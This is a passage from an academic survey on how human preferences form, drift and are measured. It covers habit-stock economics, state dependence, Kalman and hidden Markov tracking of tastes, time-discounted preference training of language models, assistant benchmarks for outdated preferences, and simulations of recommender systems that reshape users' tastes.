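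It is less clear that the change affects later choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with real money and without deceiving anyone. One of their target lotteries paid £4.20 with a 40% chance and £1.40 otherwise. Participants first chose between it and a nearly identical lottery that was plainly better or worse, for example with a top prize 20p higher or lower. The researchers assigned the better or worse version at random, which let them control whether people rejected or chose the target. Everyone then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Over eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

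The analysis covered 586 people, so it would probably have detected even a fairly small effect. But one lottery was plainly worse, which made the choice easy, so the experiment provides little evidence about dissonance after a hard choice. Preferences between lotteries with stated odds also have less room to change than preferences between holidays or posters. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no effect in an experiment that asked people to compare the items directly.

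There is also no good evidence on how long the effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues measured people again after three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that the study did not report a significant difference from the control condition at three years. Izuma and Murayama also doubt that the control was adequate, because people made the control choices three years after the original ones, and their answers may have been more or less noisy by then.

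### Habit as a stock of past consumption

Economists usually model habit by adding up past consumption. Let $c(t)$ be how much of something a person consumes on day $t$. The stock $S$ grows with consumption and loses a fraction $d$ of its size each day:

$$S(t+1) = (1-d)\,S(t) + c(t)$$

The person's utility depends on both $c$ and $S$. If a larger stock makes the next unit more attractive, the person forms a habit. If it makes the next unit less attractive, the person grows tired of it. The same equation can therefore also describe the listener who needs a rest from a song.

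Suppose $d$ is 0.2 and a canteen customer's utility for the burger, minus their utility for the salad, is $-3 + 1.2S$. If they have never eaten a burger, they prefer the salad by 3 and choose the burger about 5% of the time under the logistic choice model. The few burgers they eat build up a small stock, and the rate settles at about 7%. Suppose the same customer then spends a month on a ship that serves only burgers. Their stock rises to almost 5, and they now prefer the burger by about 3. Back in the canteen, they choose the burger about 95% of the time at first, and the rate settles at about 93%.

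The customer can stay near either level for a long time, but not in between. When the stock is 2.5, the two dishes are equally attractive and the customer chooses each half the time, which on average keeps the stock where it is. But a couple of extra burgers or salads is enough to move it towards one level or the other. From the high level, three salads in a row would bring the stock just below 2.5.

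Stigler and Becker used this kind of model to defend their view that tastes are fixed, arguing that only the stock changes. Someone who listens to a lot of classical music gets better at appreciating it, so they enjoy an hour of listening more than they used to, and they listen more. Stigler and Becker say that the listener always wanted musical enjoyment and has become better at producing it, where an observer would say that the listener has acquired a taste.

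Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the idea to addiction in 1988. In their model, having smoked more in the past makes a person worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more valuable. The smoker weighs the pleasure of today's cigarette against its effect on later wants and health. Addiction can then be a rational plan that someone follows knowingly, perhaps after a divorce or job loss has made the present matter more. The model also explains why heavy smokers often quit abruptly, since moderate smoking can be as unstable as the half-and-half diet in the canteen.

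The model assumes that people look ahead, so it predicts that smokers will smoke less now if they know cigarettes will cost more next year, because the habit will be more expensive to keep. In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found this pattern in cigarette sales in American states. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise would cut smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, as people's stocks of past smoking ran down.

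Two later studies weakened that evidence considerably. In 2004, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared rationally addictive under the standard test, which tends to give that result for any good whose total sales change slowly from year to year. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers who lack self-control and wish they could quit would also respond to future prices. Smokers' response to an announced price rise therefore shows that they think ahead, but not that they are content with their habit.

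### Could any data refute fixed tastes?

The ship's passenger wanted salads before the voyage and burgers after it. If a preference is a ranking of options, the passenger's preference between the two dishes changed. Stigler and Becker would say that it did not, because they use "tastes" to mean the whole function of $c$ and $S$, which ranks entire histories of eating the same way throughout. A rise in the stock and a rise in the taste for burgers predict the same choice at any single lunch, so observing one lunch cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

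The two accounts differ in what they allow as a cause. If $S$ can include anything that ever happened to a person, no evidence can refute the claim, because an analyst can attribute every change to a stock that nobody measured. Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis could not be proved directly. They defended it largely as a discipline, since an economist who may not attribute a change in behavior to a change of taste has to keep looking for another cause.

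Data can refute narrower versions of the model. If the stock contains only past consumption, someone who stops eating burgers for long enough must return to their original choices. In the canteen example the stock halves about every three days, so the model with those numbers would be wrong if a passenger still craved burgers after two months of salads. In 2010 Ian Crawford derived conditions, similar to Afriat's inequalities, that a purchase record must satisfy if habits depend on consumption in only a fixed number of past periods. If a record violates them, no utility function with habits of that length can explain it. Someone defending the model can always allow longer habits, but each extension makes the test easier to pass and the model less informative.

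Stigler and Becker also claimed that tastes are alike across people. Luo and colleagues cite a test of this claim by Dasgupta and others that took people's circumstances into account. Attitudes to risk were stable over time, as Stigler and Becker would expect, but differed significantly from person to person. Differences in people's pasts could explain this result only if someone can say which of those differences mattered.

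### Habit or a difference between people?

Habits make people repeat themselves, but people also repeat themselves because they differ. Suppose half the customers of a canteen choose dish A 90% of the time and the other half choose dish B 90% of the time. Each lunch is independent of the one before, so nobody has a habit. Across all the customers, the probability of choosing A on two consecutive days is

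$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41$$

Half of all lunches are A, so A follows A in 82% of cases (0.41 / 0.5) and follows B in only 18%. An analyst who had only the pooled figures would see what looks like a strong habit. A manager who believed this might give customers who eat B a month of free A to win them over, but the giveaway would not change what they chose afterwards.

Married women who worked last year are much more likely to work this year. In 1981, James Heckman distinguished two explanations for patterns like this. Working may have changed the women's skills, contacts or wishes, which he called true state dependence. Or the women who worked last year may always have been more likely to work, in which case the state dependence is spurious. The distinction matters for policy because a temporary job programme has lasting effects only if the state dependence is true.

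Analysts can separate the two with records that follow the same people over time. Within each group in the canteen, a person's chance of choosing A does not depend on what they had yesterday. The order of a person's choices is also informative, and the analyst can use it without knowing which group anyone belongs to. The table gives the probability of each of two sequences of four lunches. The last row is for a person who has no favourite but repeats yesterday's choice 70% of the time.

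| Person | A, A, B, B | A, B, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A 90% of the time | 0.81% | 0.81% |
| Chooses B 90% of the time | 0.81% | 0.81% |
| Repeats the last choice 70% of the time | 7.35% | 1.35% |

Without habits, the two sequences are equally common in any mixture of people, because both contain two As and two Bs. Habits make the sequence with fewer switches more common, in this example by a factor of more than five.

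This comparison assumes that each person's tastes are constant apart from any habit. A craving that lasts a few days would also produce runs of the same dish, even if eating the dish didn't cause the craving. To distinguish habit from craving, the analyst needs something unrelated to taste that changed the earlier choice, such as a price cut. If a customer chose dish A on Monday only because it was cheap, and is then more likely than usual to choose it on Tuesday at the normal price, Monday's lunch probably influenced Tuesday's choice.

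Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi examined these possibilities in 2010 using American households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They allowed tastes to differ between households in very flexible ways and still found that buying a brand made a household more likely to buy it again. The effect disappeared when they shuffled each household's purchases into a random order. Shuffling leaves the differences between households intact, so this suggests that the effect came from the order of the purchases. If lingering cravings caused the effect, it should have been weaker after purchases made at a discount, but they found no sign of this.

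Even true state dependence may not be a change in what people want. A shopper might rebuy a margarine to avoid the effort of comparing brands, or because trying it resolved a doubt about its quality. Dubé and colleagues concluded that a form of loyalty fitted their data better than search or learning. If learning explained the repeat purchases, for instance, its effect should shrink as a household gains experience with the brands. Their conclusion is plausible for margarine, which most shoppers know well, but less safe for a product that people have just discovered.

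### What people buy after they move

Purchase records rarely cover more than a few years, which is too short to show how slowly an old habit fades. People who move house provide a longer test. The leading brand of coffee or mayonnaise differs between parts of the United States, and someone who moves to another state faces different product ranges, prices and advertising but has the same past experience. Movers should immediately start buying like their new neighbours if only present conditions matter, and go on buying like their old ones if only the past matters.

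Bart Bronnenberg, Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow used this idea in a 2012 study. They combined the purchases of about 38,000 households in 238 types of packaged goods with a survey of where people had lived and when they had moved. Soon after moving, migrants' purchases had shifted about 60% of the way from the old state's pattern to the new state's. The remaining gap took more than 20 years to halve, and a trace was still detectable after 50.

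Suppose a brand of coffee has 70% of sales in the state people leave and 30% in the state they move to. New arrivals would buy it about 46% of the time, and still slightly more than 38% of the time after 20 years. Lifelong residents using the same shops would buy it 30% of the time. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated that brand preferences of this kind account for 40% of the geographical variation in market shares.

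In the stock model, a gap that halves in 20 years shrinks by about 3.4% a year. The stock of habit itself must decay faster than that, because the migrants still buy some of the old brand, which adds to the stock. If the old brand were not sold in the new state, their habit would presumably fade sooner.

The main weakness is that people choose whether and where to move. Those who leave a state may never have shared its tastes, and may pick a destination where they feel at home. That could explain some of the immediate 60%, since these people might have bought like their new neighbours before they moved. It is a poor explanation of the slow part, in which people who moved long ago resemble their neighbours more than recent arrivals do. But most of the evidence for the slow part comes from comparing people who moved at different times, not from following the same migrants for decades. Someone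 who moved in 1960 may have differed from someone who moved in 2000 for reasons unrelated to how long ago they moved.

The purchases also don't show whether migrants enjoy the familiar coffee more or believe it is better because they have never given the local brand a fair trial. A blind tasting could help distinguish these explanations. If migrants still chose the old brand with the labels hidden, their palates would have adapted to it. If they didn't, they would be attached to the name, which could be because they believe the coffee is better or because they prefer the brand itself.

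## Tracking preferences that drift over time

The preferences of the migrants who kept buying their old brand of coffee changed so slowly that a purchase from last year would still be good evidence of what they wanted. Other tastes may change within weeks. To estimate what someone prefers today, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each old answer. The right weight depends on how fast the preference changes and how noisy the answers are.

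### A random walk seen through noisy ratings

Suppose a canteen customer rates burgers after every lunch. As in the earlier model of noisy ratings, each rating is their real liking $T_t$ plus a random error. In the simplest model of drift, that liking also takes a small random step $v_t$ between ratings:

$$T_t = T_{t-1} + v_t$$

This model treats a drifting preference as a random walk whose steps have variance $q$. Each step is permanent, as in Kiley and Vaisey's active updating, but the model also allows for rating errors with variance $r$.

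Before a new rating arrives, the analyst has an estimate $m$ whose error has variance $P$. The rating $x$ is a second estimate of the same liking, with error variance $r$. The analyst can combine the two by moving a fraction $K$ of the way from the old estimate to the rating:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + K(x - m)$$

The two errors are unrelated, so the error variance of the combination is $(1-K)^2P + K^2r$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the most accurate choice:

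$$K = \frac{P}{P + r}$$

With that choice, the error variance after the rating is $(1-K)P$. The customer's liking then takes another step, so $P$ becomes $(1-K)P + q$ before the next rating. Repeating these two calculations for each new rating is called Kalman filtering.

If the step variance is 0.1 and the noise variance is 4, $P$ settles at about 0.68 and $K$ at about 0.15. A customer with an estimated liking of 5 who gives a rating of 8 therefore moves to about 5.4. Each later rating reduces this one's influence by about 15%, so the estimate depends mainly on the last several ratings.

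| Step variance (noise variance 4) | Weight of the newest rating | Combined weight of the latest ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 99% |

With no drift, $P$ shrinks after every rating and $K$ falls towards zero. If the analyst starts with no information, the tenth rating gets a weight of 1/10 and the hundredth a weight of 1/100, so the estimate is a plain average of the ratings so far. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, which uses the filter to model how people learn, points out that only the ratios between the variances matter, so doubling both $q$ and $r$ leaves every weight the same.

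*A simple model for learning in volatile environments* notes that the ordinary filter requires a constant and known step variance. This poorly describes someone whose tastes hardly move for years and then shift after the birth of a child. The paper extends the filter to estimate the step variance as it goes along. Another weakness is that a random walk has no usual level to return to, whereas Kiley and Vaisey found that most survey answers tend to return to one.

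### Jumps, trends and single days

Some preferences change suddenly instead of drifting. For example, a customer may start a diet, give it up and start again. A hidden Markov model describes such a person as being in one of a few states, with a certain chance of switching at each step. The analyst can't observe the state and has to infer it from the person's choices.

Suppose a customer takes the salad 88% of the time in a salad phase and 12% of the time in a burger phase, and has a 2% chance of switching phase before each lunch. After a long run of salads, a single burger raises the probability that the customer is in a burger phase to only 15%. A second burger in a row raises it to 59% and a third to 91%. If a salad follows the first burger instead, the probability drops back to about 3%. A stray burger therefore has little lasting effect on the model's estimate, but a real switch still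 changes it quickly. However, the analyst has to choose the number of phases, and a customer whose tastes change gradually will not fit them well.

Film ratings led to a model that combines several kinds of change. Netflix ran a contest to predict its subscribers' star ratings, and released over 100 million dated ratings from about 480,000 people. Koren, in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, predicted person $u$'s rating of film $i$ at time $t$ as

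$$\text{rating} = \mu + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i \cdot p_u(t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_i(t)$ is how far the film's ratings are above or below average, and $b_u(t)$ is how generously the person rates films. The last term compares the film's attributes $q_i$ with the preference vector $p_u(t)$, which lists how much the person likes each attribute. For example, say the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less than most people. The prediction is then 3.9 stars before adding the term for Joe's tastes.

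Each number in the preference vector has a stable part, a gradual trend and a separate adjustment for every day on which the person rated films:

$$p_{uk}(t) = p_{uk} + \alpha_{uk}\,\text{dev}_u(t) + p_{uk,t}$$

The magnitude of $\text{dev}_u(t)$ grows with the time between $t$ and the person's average rating date, and its sign is opposite before and after that date. The model also divides generosity into a stable part, a trend and daily adjustments. The daily adjustments keep one good mood, or one evening when somebody else used the account, from distorting the stable part and the trend. They do not directly help to predict ratings on future days, because the model sets them to zero for those days.

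Much of the change in the data was in how people used the stars. A model without time effects or personal tastes had a typical prediction error of 0.980 stars. Allowing films' popularity and people's rating habits to vary over time reduced the error to 0.956, nearly as low as the 0.951 of Netflix's own system. Daily adjustments for each person's generosity helped most. The average rating across all users also jumped from about 3.4 to 3.6 stars in early 2004. An analyst who left out these effects could easily mistake a change in how people rate for a change in what they like.

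Letting tastes vary as well improved the results further. The full model with 20 attributes per film outperformed a similar model with 200 attributes but no time effects. *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (2015) instead models the vectors for both people and items as random walks.

### Goals that change during a task

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from a sequence of actions. Suppose someone in the canteen walks to the salad bar, turns round and takes a burger. They may have changed their mind, or they may have only gone there for a fork. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that infinitely many sets of utilities can fit the same behaviour even when goals stay fixed. If goals can change at any moment, an analyst can explain every action by a new goal, so the data rule out almost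 nothing.

Researchers therefore restrict how goals can change. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) reviews earlier methods that allow different goals in different recordings but only one goal within each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) favours explanations in which a person pursues the same subgoal for a while. *Efficient Reward Identification* looks for explanations in which utilities change only a few times or are built from the same few features throughout.

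*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) lets utilities jump as in a hidden Markov model, but its algorithm is not given the switching probabilities. The algorithm tracks the jumps by updating its estimate with a constant step size, much as a Kalman filter does once its gain has settled. If the step size shrank over time, as it does in many learning algorithms, the estimate would eventually stop responding to changes.

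### What recommenders use now

Recommendation research has moved on from most of these models and now relies heavily on sequence models such as SASRec and BERT4Rec, which take a person's purchases in order and predict the next one. They learn from many other customers' records how much an old purchase still matters, so nobody has to specify a rate of drift. However, they do not estimate noise and change separately, so they are less useful for finding out whether someone's preferences have changed.

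Adding an explicit model of drift may not make predictions much better. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) used a language model to summarize each month of a customer's Amazon reviews, then modelled the direction in which the summaries were moving. The system scored 0.0643 on a measure of how high it ranks the customer's actual next item. It scored 0.0642 without the training objective for gradual change and 0.0633 without splitting the history into months. UniSRec, an existing sequence model that also reads product descriptions, scored 0.0641.

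Bae argues that drift is pervasive, because the mix of product categories in a customer's record differed between neighbouring months by an average of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. But sparse data can produce a figure like this without any drift. Someone whose tastes never change, and who buys one item a month at random from five categories they like equally, would have an average difference of 0.8.

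### Training language models on ageing comparisons

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the logistic choice model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It gives every comparison equal weight, regardless of age. If people's preferences have changed since some of the data were collected, the old comparisons contradict the new ones and look like labelling errors.

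Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed non-stationary DPO, which gives older comparisons less weight. If comparison $i$ dates from time $t_i$ and the present is $T$, training minimizes

$$\sum_i -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $h_i$ measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

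Suppose people's preferences reverse 20 steps before the end of a 100-step dataset. Ordinary DPO puts 80% of the weight on comparisons that are now wrong. A discount of 0.95 per step puts about 65% of the weight on the newest 20 steps, so the current preference outweighs the old one.

The experiments tested non-stationary DPO on simulated changes of this kind. In one, the labels came from one automatic judge up to a certain date and from another afterwards. When most labels reversed and the change was recent, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on the new preferences than the ordinary method. In another experiment, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for the ordinary method. The two methods did equally well when there was no drift.

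These results show that discounting works when old data are badly out of date, but not that real data are usually so outdated. In the simulations with two judges, at least half of the labels reversed at the switch, a much larger change than researchers have found in most panels of real people. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also used the date of the change to choose $\gamma$, which a company would rarely know. Discounting also has a weaker theoretical guarantee. Halving their upper limit on the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for methods that assume fixed preferences, because the limit shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data rather than the square root.

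Koren tried the same kind of discounting on film ratings and found that predictions improved as the discount got weaker, and were best with no discount. People's tastes did change, but many of their old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped to show which films appeal to the same people. The average subscriber had rated only 208 films, so discarding old ratings left too little data to learn from. Discounting makes more sense when new data are plentiful and old answers are likely to be wrong.

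### Updating from reactions, or only after a change

Methods published in 2026 adjust a model to an individual during use. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the user's next message as feedback. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method gives the model this objection as a hint and recalculates the probability of each word in its original reply. Training then makes the model less likely to use the words whose probability fell and more likely to use those whose probability rose.

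After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers, a separate model rated the adapted system's answers better than the original's over 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the system's behaviour soon reversed too. Replies unrelated to the previous answer, such as a question about arithmetic, caused almost no update.

A relevant reply can still reflect a temporary situation. Someone who asks for a shorter answer because they are about to catch a train may want long ones again tomorrow. The simulated user's preference changed only once, in a deliberate reversal, so the test shows that the method can follow a lasting change but not whether it can ignore a temporary one.

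Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, try to avoid this problem by updating only on writing that shows signs of drift. Each user has an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a general language model. A new piece of the user's writing gets a high drift score if it is less probable with the adapter than without it. The score is also higher for text that is probable under the general model, which helps to exclude gibberish. The system trains the adapter on the highest-scoring pieces, then stores the ones that are still hard to predict so that it can refer to them later. On personal reviews and research abstracts, this selective training improved results by 8.0% compared with training on everything.

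The score does not measure whether a change lasts. An unusual review of a present for a nephew could score as high as the first sign of a new hobby. The system also selects a fixed share of the highest scores in each period, so it will update even when the user's preferences have stayed the same.

Kim and Kim have better evidence of change than monthly differences. They divided each reviewer's history into five periods and compared changes over time with random differences within the same person's writing. Between the first and last periods, reviews changed 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as the random baseline, depending on the measure. They caution that not every change is a change of preference, and a reviewer may have bought different products.

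### Can AI assistants notice an outdated preference?

Li and colleagues used their 13-week survey of everyday preferences to design HorizonBench, a test of AI assistants with 360 simulated users. Each user has about six months of conversations, averaging 4,300 messages per user. Life events sometimes change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. For example, a user who likes to explore ideas through questions becomes a chief executive and then wants direct advice. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant must pick the reply that suits her current preference from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

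The benchmark has 4,245 questions, of which 59% concern a changed preference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers, the outdated preference would account for 25% of them. Its share was higher than that for all 25 models, averaging 29.2%.

The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave 45,006 candidates to five models without the conversation history and kept only the 9% that all five got wrong. This removed questions that common sense could answer, but it left many whose correct answer looks unlikely without the history. A model that relies on common sense can therefore do worse than random guessing, and ten of the 25 models scored below 20%. When they required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8% therefore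 doesn't estimate how often an assistant would misjudge a real user.

Models also did badly on preferences that had not changed. Their accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences, so failing to notice change is a consistent problem but a small part of the total difficulty.

An experiment with two newer models gives stronger evidence that models often fail to infer a new preference from an event. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help (27.0% and 58.0%), so the difficulty was not just finding the right messages. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. The models could therefore use the new preference once someone stated it. GPT-6 Astra still got only about half the questions right, so it had other difficulties too.

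Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference on 52 of 60 questions (86.7%). The results on the other eight suggest that some of the benchmark's answers are debatable, since becoming a chief executive, for example, does not make everyone want direct advice.

Search tools made the results worse. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's score dropped from 52.1% to 42.2% when it received ten messages selected by keyword search instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of ten messages would have found it for 22.1%. Keyword search may miss these conversations because a message about a new job, for example, may contain no words about how the user likes to receive advice.

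A model trained to do well on HorizonBench could learn to predict change too often. Most of the benchmark's questions are about changed preferences, but only 17.5% of the events in the researchers' survey met their definition of a change.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used records of social media activity to build another test of AI assistants. Of the 1,554 sustained interests it counted over 30 days, 77% were reinforced by repeated activity, 13% faded, 8% were emerging and 1% were short bursts. These figures suggest that most interests last for a month, but they are weak evidence about individuals. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset creates each user by pooling about ten real people with similar interests and resampling their activity. An interest that seems to fade may therefore have belonged to someone whose activity appears less often later in the record.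 The paper also counted only interests with repeated evidence, which favours those that last. Activity also depends on what the feed shows people, which may itself change their interests.

One part of PersonaMem-v3 tests whether a model stops using a temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, after it has ended. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated interest in 26% of cases when it used a regularly rewritten summary of the user, and in 51% when it retrieved separate stored facts. A search for facts about travel will still find the cruise after the holiday, but a model can remove it when rewriting a summary.

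### Mistaking noise for change, and change for noise

Methods that discount old answers need an assumption about how quickly preferences change. A model that allows for drift will treat some noise as change, but without that allowance it will treat real change as noise. To compare the effects of these mistakes, the table gives the typical error in the burger example after 100 ratings with a noise variance of 4.

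| What really happens | Average of all 100 ratings | Kalman filter that expects a step variance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Liking never changes | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Liking drifts with a step variance of 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.76 |

Even if the customer's liking never changes, the filter's estimate moves up and down by about half a point. On a chart, the customer would appear to like burgers less for a while and then more again. If their liking does drift, the average includes many outdated ratings, and an analyst who trusts it will dismiss the customer's new ratings as noise.

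*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* emphasizes that drift and noise should have opposite effects on learning. More drift is a reason to give each new rating more weight, and more noise is a reason to give it less. An analyst who wrongly blames drift for erratic ratings will therefore adjust the weight in the wrong direction.

A long enough record can distinguish drift from noise. For ratings $k$ lunches apart, the average squared difference is $2r + kq$, where $r$ is the noise variance and $q$ is the variance of each drift step. If $r = 4$ and there is no drift, this is 8 at any distance. If $q = 0.1$, it is 8.1 for consecutive ratings and 13 for ratings 50 lunches apart. The difference between consecutive ratings is almost entirely noise, so the analyst has to compare ratings that are far apart to find the drift, and a short record contains few such pairs.

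Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, tested how well standard methods estimate drift and noise together. They simulated records of 100 observations from a model like the random walk, but with a true value that tended to return to an average. In 29.6% of the simulations, estimates of the true value had errors at least 50% larger than with the correct variances. The problems were worst when noise was larger than real movement, which is when a filter is most needed. They were milder for a pure random walk. In several of the bad cases they examined, the fitted model estimated almost no noise, so its estimates followed the errors in the data.

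When the researchers supplied the correct amount of noise, the share of badly estimated simulations fell to 5.0%. Preference researchers can roughly estimate noise by retesting people a few days apart. Records of purchases, clicks and conversations rarely include retests, so analysts who use them usually have to estimate noise and drift from the same data.

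## Modelling how recommendations change preferences

A Kalman filter models a person's tastes as drifting regardless of what the analyst does. That assumption is unsafe for a recommendation system, because what it shows people may be causing the drift. If it is, the rule for how preferences change has to include the recommendations.

In each round of the loop, the recommender policy shows an item, and the person reacts by clicking, rating or watching for a while. The experience shifts the person's preference vector slightly, and the policy then picks the next item. The policy observes only the person's reactions, not the preference vector.

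*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as two linked systems, each of which takes the other's output as its input. In its example, a viewer's attention span halves at every step and then grows by the quality of the video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. Suppose every video has a quality of 1 and the viewer starts with an attention span of 4. They watch for 4 minutes, then 3, then 2.5, and eventually settle at about 2. A policy that assumed fixed tastes would lower its estimate of how much the viewer had liked these videos all along, when in fact the viewer got bored.

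### Exposure, conditioning and adaptation

Curmei and colleagues wrote update rules for three effects from psychology: repeated exposure, hedonic adaptation, and operant conditioning, which is the tendency to do more of whatever has turned out well. Let $\pi_t$ be the person's preference vector and $v_t$ the attributes of the item they see. Their rating $r_t$ is $\pi_t \cdot v_t$ plus noise. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the preferences change.

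$$\text{exposure: } \pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

$$\text{conditioning: } \pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,(\text{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t - \pi_t)$$

$$\text{adaptation: } \pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(\bar\pi - \pi_t)$$

Under the exposure rule, a person moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards whatever they see, even if they dislike it. Under the adaptation rule, they return to a fixed baseline $\bar\pi$ whatever they see. Conditioning depends on the surprise $s_t$, which compares the rating with an average $\bar r_t$ of the person's past ratings:

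$$s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

The paper prints this difference in reverse, as the past average minus the rating. That must be a mistake, because people would then like an item more after being disappointed by it, and the paper describes the opposite. With the rating first, people move towards items that were better than they expected and away from items that were worse.

Curmei and colleagues use the example of Alice, who dislikes sport. Suppose her liking for sport starts at −0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the policy shows her only sport videos, which score 1 on the sport attribute. The table leaves out noise, and each new rating makes up a tenth of her past average.

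| Rule | Start | After 1 video | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Conditioning, past average 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.56 | −0.59 |
| Conditioning, past average −0.9 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Adaptation, baseline 0 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.36 |

In both conditioning rows, Alice rates the first video −0.5. Her liking then moves in opposite directions because she was used to better videos in one row and worse videos in the other.

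The exposure rule also changes Alice's liking for topics she isn't shown. If her liking for cooking starts at 0.8, three sport videos with no cooking in them lower it to 0.58. This drop is an assumption of the formula, and experiments that measure how much people like things they have seen provide no evidence for it. *Ex2Vec* (2023) objects that a linear rule like this misses how the exposure effect levels off and then reverses. Under the rule, each sport video raises Alice's liking for sport by less than the one before, but her liking never falls, however many she watches.

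Curmei and colleagues simulated users who followed each rule. The recommendation policy estimated users' tastes from their ratings and then chose items in one of four ways. It picked items at random, repeated one item, picked the item with the highest predicted rating, or favoured items with high predicted ratings while keeping some variety.

Exposure users who saw random items ended up roughly neutral about everything, because the items pulled their tastes in all directions. When the policy always picked the top prediction, their tastes came to match an item that it showed repeatedly. When the policy included some variety, their tastes shifted among the items, and they gave higher ratings partly because the recommendations had changed their tastes.

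Under the conditioning rule, users' preferences swung up and down. When an item was better than expected, users liked it more, so the policy showed it again and they liked it even more. Once their expectations had caught up, a slightly disappointing experience was enough to start a decline that ended in almost complete indifference. Their expectations then fell until something else surprised them. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such swings in psychological research, so looking for them in real users would be a useful test of the rule.

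Adaptation users returned to their baseline under every policy. When the researchers combined adaptation with another rule, it limited how far tastes moved.

The simulations also show how a policy can do well on ordinary measures by changing its users. Curmei and colleagues designed one that recommends only items in the direction a user's tastes have just moved. The standard policy makes the best possible trade-off between average rating and variety when tastes are fixed, but for exposure users the new policy beat it on both by moving their tastes around faster. A company that tracked only ratings and variety would count this as an improvement.

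### When two rules become the same equation

Suppose the policy always shows the same item $v$. The exposure rule is then

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v - \pi_t)$$

which is also the adaptation rule with a baseline of $v$. The sport videos may have turned Alice into a fan. Or she may have been a fan for years who lost interest during her team's bad season and was recovering anyway. Her ratings would be identical in the two cases, so this is an identification problem.

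Showing her something other than sport can reveal which rule applies. After three sport videos, both rules give her a liking of −0.09 for sport and 0.58 for cooking. If the next ten videos are all about cooking, the rules give very different results.

| After ten cooking videos | Exposure | Adaptation to a baseline of pure sport |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for sport | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| Liking for cooking | 0.85 | 0.20 |

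Alice's ratings of the cooking videos rise under one rule and fall under the other, so the policy could use them to distinguish the rules without observing her preferences.

This problem will often arise with a successful recommender, because it looks for items that match a person's lasting tastes. The item it shows most may well be close to the baseline the person would have returned to anyway. A varied feed doesn't always solve the problem. If the policy draws items at random from a fixed mix, the exposure rule moves people on average towards the middle of that mix, just as adaptation to that point would. The analyst has to check whether liking changes after particular items, for example whether Alice rates cooking higher after a run of cooking videos.

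The recommended item also determines what the policy can learn about the user. A sport video may change Alice's liking for cooking, but her rating of the video doesn't show how much she likes cooking. *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (2024) derives how much data is needed to learn hidden linear dynamics when the input affects both the change and the measurement. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives ratings under changing preferences as an example of such a system. These mathematical results assume that the form of the model is known, so an analyst of real users would first have to establish that the form is right.

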